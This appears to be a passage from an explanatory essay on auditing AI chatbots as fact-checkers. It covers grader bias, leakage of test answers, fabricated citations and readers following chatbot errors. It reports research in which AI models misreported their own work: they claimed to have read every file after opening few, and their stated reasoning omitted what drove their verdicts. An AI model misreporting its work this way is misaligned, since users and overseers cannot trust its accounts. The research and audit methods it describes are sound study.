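One research team paid its annotators $7.50 per claim. At that rate, checking 1,800 claims would cost $13,500. Political claims can take much longer to check than the statements those annotators were given. A professional who needed a full day for each claim would take about seven years to check 1,800.

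Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them. The audit, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union, is one of the largest by humans so far. An even split would give about 750 answers per chatbot, enough to measure a rate of 20% to within three percentage points. But the audit covered 14 languages, which leaves only about 54 answers per chatbot in each language and a margin of error of 11 points.

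Auditing a larger sample does not remove errors in the human verdicts. If the checker and its auditors are each right on 95% of claims with two possible verdicts, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of claims. The measured error rate will therefore be almost double the true rate of 5%.

### Models as graders

Because human graders are expensive, many researchers use a language model instead. A program sends the model the answer being tested, written criteria and sometimes a reference verdict or evidence, and the model returns a label or score. If the model has a reference verdict, it only has to judge whether two answers match; otherwise it has to check the facts itself, as a second fact-checker.

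A language model that grades verdicts using its own knowledge will approve a wrong one whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. These errors can rank a worse model above a better one, as can errors in human reference verdicts.

Using a different kind of grader to audit a language model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of grader. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels. The language models also made nearly all the confident errors that one decision model made. The researchers could not tell whether these results came from shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria or disagreement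 among the human raters.

Using more graders also has limits. All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. An auditor who asked people to review only the items on which the judges disagreed would have missed those 29.

Forum AI checked its graders against experts before using them to score 12,542 chatbot answers about news and public affairs. Its *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how experts applied draft criteria to real answers and the company revised the criteria until the experts' judgements were consistent. The company then adjusted the graders until they agreed with the expert consensus 86% of the time, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*.

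Whether 86% agreement with experts is good depends on how common errors are. The graders found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers. If experts had found the same share, a grader that never reported an error would have agreed with them 70% of the time. The announcement does not give separate agreement figures for factual errors, political slant and poor sources, all of which the graders assessed.

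The graders found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Random grading mistakes can't explain these gaps because they would tend to narrow them, but a grader biased towards one company's models could widen them. Forum AI did not name the grading models in its announcement, so readers can't rule out such bias from the announcement alone.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports a human audit in which VeriScore was much more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. VeriScore splits a long answer into claims and has a model compare each with ten web search results. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65%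 of its "unsupported" ones.

The program probably mislabels claims mainly because it calls a true claim "unsupported" when its search finds no evidence. Suppose it labels 60 of 100 claims "supported" and 40 "unsupported". At the error rates found in the audit, about 58 of the first group and 14 of the second would actually have support. That makes 72 in all, so the program would understate the share of supported claims by 12 percentage points. This correction is itself uncertain, because the two researchers disagreed with each other on 22% of the claims.

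The results also depended on the choice of evidence and grader. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. On a separate test of short answers, replacing the grader changed up to a third of the labels. An auditor who changed the evidence or the grader between two audits could mistake the effect for a change in the checker.

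A third study measured how often a grader gives the same verdict when it repeats a judgment. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave models sets of files to review and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade whether their reports were honest about files they had not opened. The grader judged 774 incomplete reviews eight times each, from identical input, and gave the same verdict all eight times on 705 of them (91%).

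The repeat test did not compare the grades with human ones, so it shows that they were stable but not that they were correct. All eight grades came from the same model under the same instructions, so any misunderstanding would recur. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 21 of 240 files but reported that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files". The grader classed this as failing to mention the gap, rather than as an explicit false claim to have read everything. A person might reasonably disagree, and eight identical grades would not show which judgment was right.

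### Changing systems and published answers

Even a sound audit can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. In 2024, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues tested how often Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer questions about elections (*DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, 2025). When they repeated part of the test three months later, the refusal rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. They discovered the change by chance. Refusals are not errors, but a company can make changes that affect accuracy just as quietly.

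The auditor also has to choose whether to test a chatbot through its API or its app, since results from the API may not apply to the app, as the gap between Grok's API and its bot on X suggests. Stanusch and colleagues write that companies rarely offer researchers API access to the chatbots themselves, so they had to build software that submitted questions through the website and collected the answers, using Dutch internet addresses to resemble a Dutch user.

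The same model can also perform differently depending on who runs it. Smyth and colleagues accessed one DeepSeek model through two hosting companies. It failed to report 61% of the errors planted in the files when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did. With 50 reviews per company, chance may account for part of the difference. Still, an auditor who recorded only the model's name would have missed the hosting company as a possible cause.

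Information saved about a user can also change which sources a model cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models identical search results for questions about the 2026 midterms and varied only a short note about the user. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. An audit from a new account would miss these effects. Hagar measured citations rather than verdicts. He ran the models in his own open software, so the sizes of the effects may differ in ChatGPT or Claude, whose memory systems outsiders can't fully inspect.

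Test claims get easier over time because of leakage, which occurs when the reference verdict is in what a model learned or retrieves. Suppose a checker is right on 95% of claims when it finds a published verdict and on 60% when it has to work from other evidence. If it finds a verdict for 20% of the test claims in the first month, it will score 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. If it finds one for 80% a year later, it will score 88%, even though it is no better at checking. Publishing the audit worsens leakage by putting the answers online. For example, Lenz's own pages turned up as sources in its test of five models.

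An auditor can reduce leakage by submitting claims before anyone has published a verdict, as Full Fact did, or by keeping the test secret. Smyth and colleagues share their test files only with researchers they have vetted, who must agree not to train models on them. But secrecy prevents most outsiders from checking the audit, which needs to be checked just as the fact-checker does.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

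An auditor could assess the checker's reasons instead of comparing its verdict with a reference. But a model can reach a verdict in one way and justify it in another. It might find and adopt PolitiFact's rating of Warren's claim about electricity bills, then write an explanation that cites only the federal price data. Even if the explanation were correct, it would not show how the model handles a claim that PolitiFact has not rated. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' written reasoning left out what had influenced the answer.

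An auditor can test for this by changing the evidence and asking again. If the verdict stays the same after the auditor removes or alters the price data, those data were probably not decisive. The auditor needs control over what the model reads, which public apps do not provide.

A model's account of its own work is also unreliable. The models tested by Smyth and colleagues left at least one file unopened in 68% of their reviews. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read them all. The researchers designed these tasks to demand thoroughness, so the rates may not apply to fact-checking. They are still a good reason not to accept a chatbot's statement that it has reviewed several sources.

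A model can open a document and still misread it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, it sometimes described the correct version of the faulty step and approved the proof. A fact-checker could make the same kind of mistake with a report that resembles one it has seen many times.

Citations are easier to audit because anyone can try to open the cited page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. It also describes an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the associated statement in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reviews several such studies, including one in which only 51.5% of cited statements had full support. The figures differ partly because the studies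 tested different systems and used different standards for "support".

Source quality is a poor guide to an answer's accuracy. Claude had the best average source quality in Forum AI's test, but the graders found errors in 41% of its answers. It attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, although NPR had credited them to Adelita Grijalva. Anyone who opened the NPR article could have caught the mistake, but *Verified Misguidance* cites evidence that more citations make an answer seem more credible whether or not they support it.

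### Readers as the last check

If nobody audits a verdict, only the reader is left to notice an error. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan, Yang and Menczer, PNAS, 2024) reports an experiment with 2,159 Americans. They saw 40 political headlines, half of them true, and were asked either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, and some saw ChatGPT's or could choose to see them.

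ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. Human fact-checks raised discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones, by 18 percentage points. Showing everyone ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance.

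Participants tended to follow ChatGPT's errors. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by about 13 points. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure, perhaps because people took its uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. The first result rests on only four headlines and the second on two. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which DeVerna told PsyPost was outdated, and a single reply per headline.

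In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (July 2026), He, Horne and Nevo built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search. One drew on left-leaning outlets and argued from the left, and the other did the same for the right. The 705 participants each rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed them with a chatbot, and rated them again. In the first experiment they used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one.

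| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a chatbot's wrong verdict shifted people's views about as much as a correct one, even though they could see the sources and ask as many questions as they liked. People followed wrong verdicts less on false headlines, so they may have noticed some errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the headlines the chatbots got wrong may have been harder for people to judge too.

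Seeing the chatbot as politically distant did not protect participants from its errors. Perceived political closeness made little difference overall. The main exception was that participants' trust rose less when a chatbot they saw as distant confirmed a true headline unfavourable to their side.

The chatbots were right on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. Many of the headlines came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which He and colleagues had instructed the chatbots to cite where possible. The chatbots would probably be wrong more often on claims that no one had checked.

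A persuasive explanation can also make an error harder to notice. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 paid online workers check claims with a model's explanations or a search engine. They found that models help except when the models are, in the words of the paper's full title, "convincingly wrong".

People may get worse at checking if they rely on a chatbot for long. The MIT Media Lab had 67 participants judge news items, first alone and then with a chatbot, in three sessions over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, according to Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification*, but they got worse at judging new items without it over the month. The study was too small to show how general the decline is.

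### What stops the regress in practice

The chain of checkers can end at a primary record that anyone can look up. If PolitiFact and a chatbot disagree about how much household electricity prices rose, an auditor can settle the question with federal price data. But those data don't determine whether Warren's claim deserves Mostly False or Half True, so an audit should score the facts separately from the label. Smyth and colleagues used records in a similar way. They used ordinary program code to compare the models' logs with the files and establish which files the models had opened, and had the grader judge only how the models had described their work.

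When records can't settle a question, auditors can have people check a random sample without seeing the model's verdict or the grader's. These checks can also be used to correct a model grader's results. Suppose a grader approves 9,000 verdicts and rejects 1,000, and people who check 300 from each group find that 3% of the approved verdicts and 65% of the rejected ones are wrong. The estimated number of errors is 0.03 × 9,000 + 0.65 × 1,000 = 920, an error rate of 9.2%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

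Without the grader, the same 600 human checks would give a margin of 2.3 points, and an auditor would need about 970 checks to match the margin obtained with the grader. The grader therefore replaces less than half of the human work. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating a grader separately for each model it assesses, because its errors depend on which mistakes it shares with that model.

The auditor should also use a fixed version of the system where possible and publish a log of each test. Hagar's software records the instructions, the user's saved information, the search results and every request to the model. It can run the tests in random order, so that a change to the model partway through does not affect only one group of questions. Another researcher can use the log to rescore the answers or find out why a later test came out differently. A fixed version will not match the public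 app for long, so the auditor has to repeat the test on the current app with new claims.

Finally, someone other than the developer should do the audit, though outside auditors can have interests too. Forum AI is a start-up whose business is evaluating models. Campbell Brown, a former head of news at Meta, co-founded it with $3 million in initial funding, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025). The broadcasters in the EBU's audit produce the kind of news that chatbots summarise. These interests are a reason to publish individual answers and grades so that others can check them, although having an interest does not by itself make an auditor's results wrong.

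The law gives outsiders only limited help. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, and Stanusch and colleagues argue that this covers Copilot because it is part of Bing. In 2024 the European Commission twice asked Bing for information about the risks generative AI poses to elections, but Bing's answers are not public.

Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says that fact-checking systems should be transparent and continually audited. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that this is not happening, and quotes Martel as seeing "no corporate will to invest heavily" in such work. Full Fact's daily benchmark does some of this auditing, but without access to the companies' internal records.
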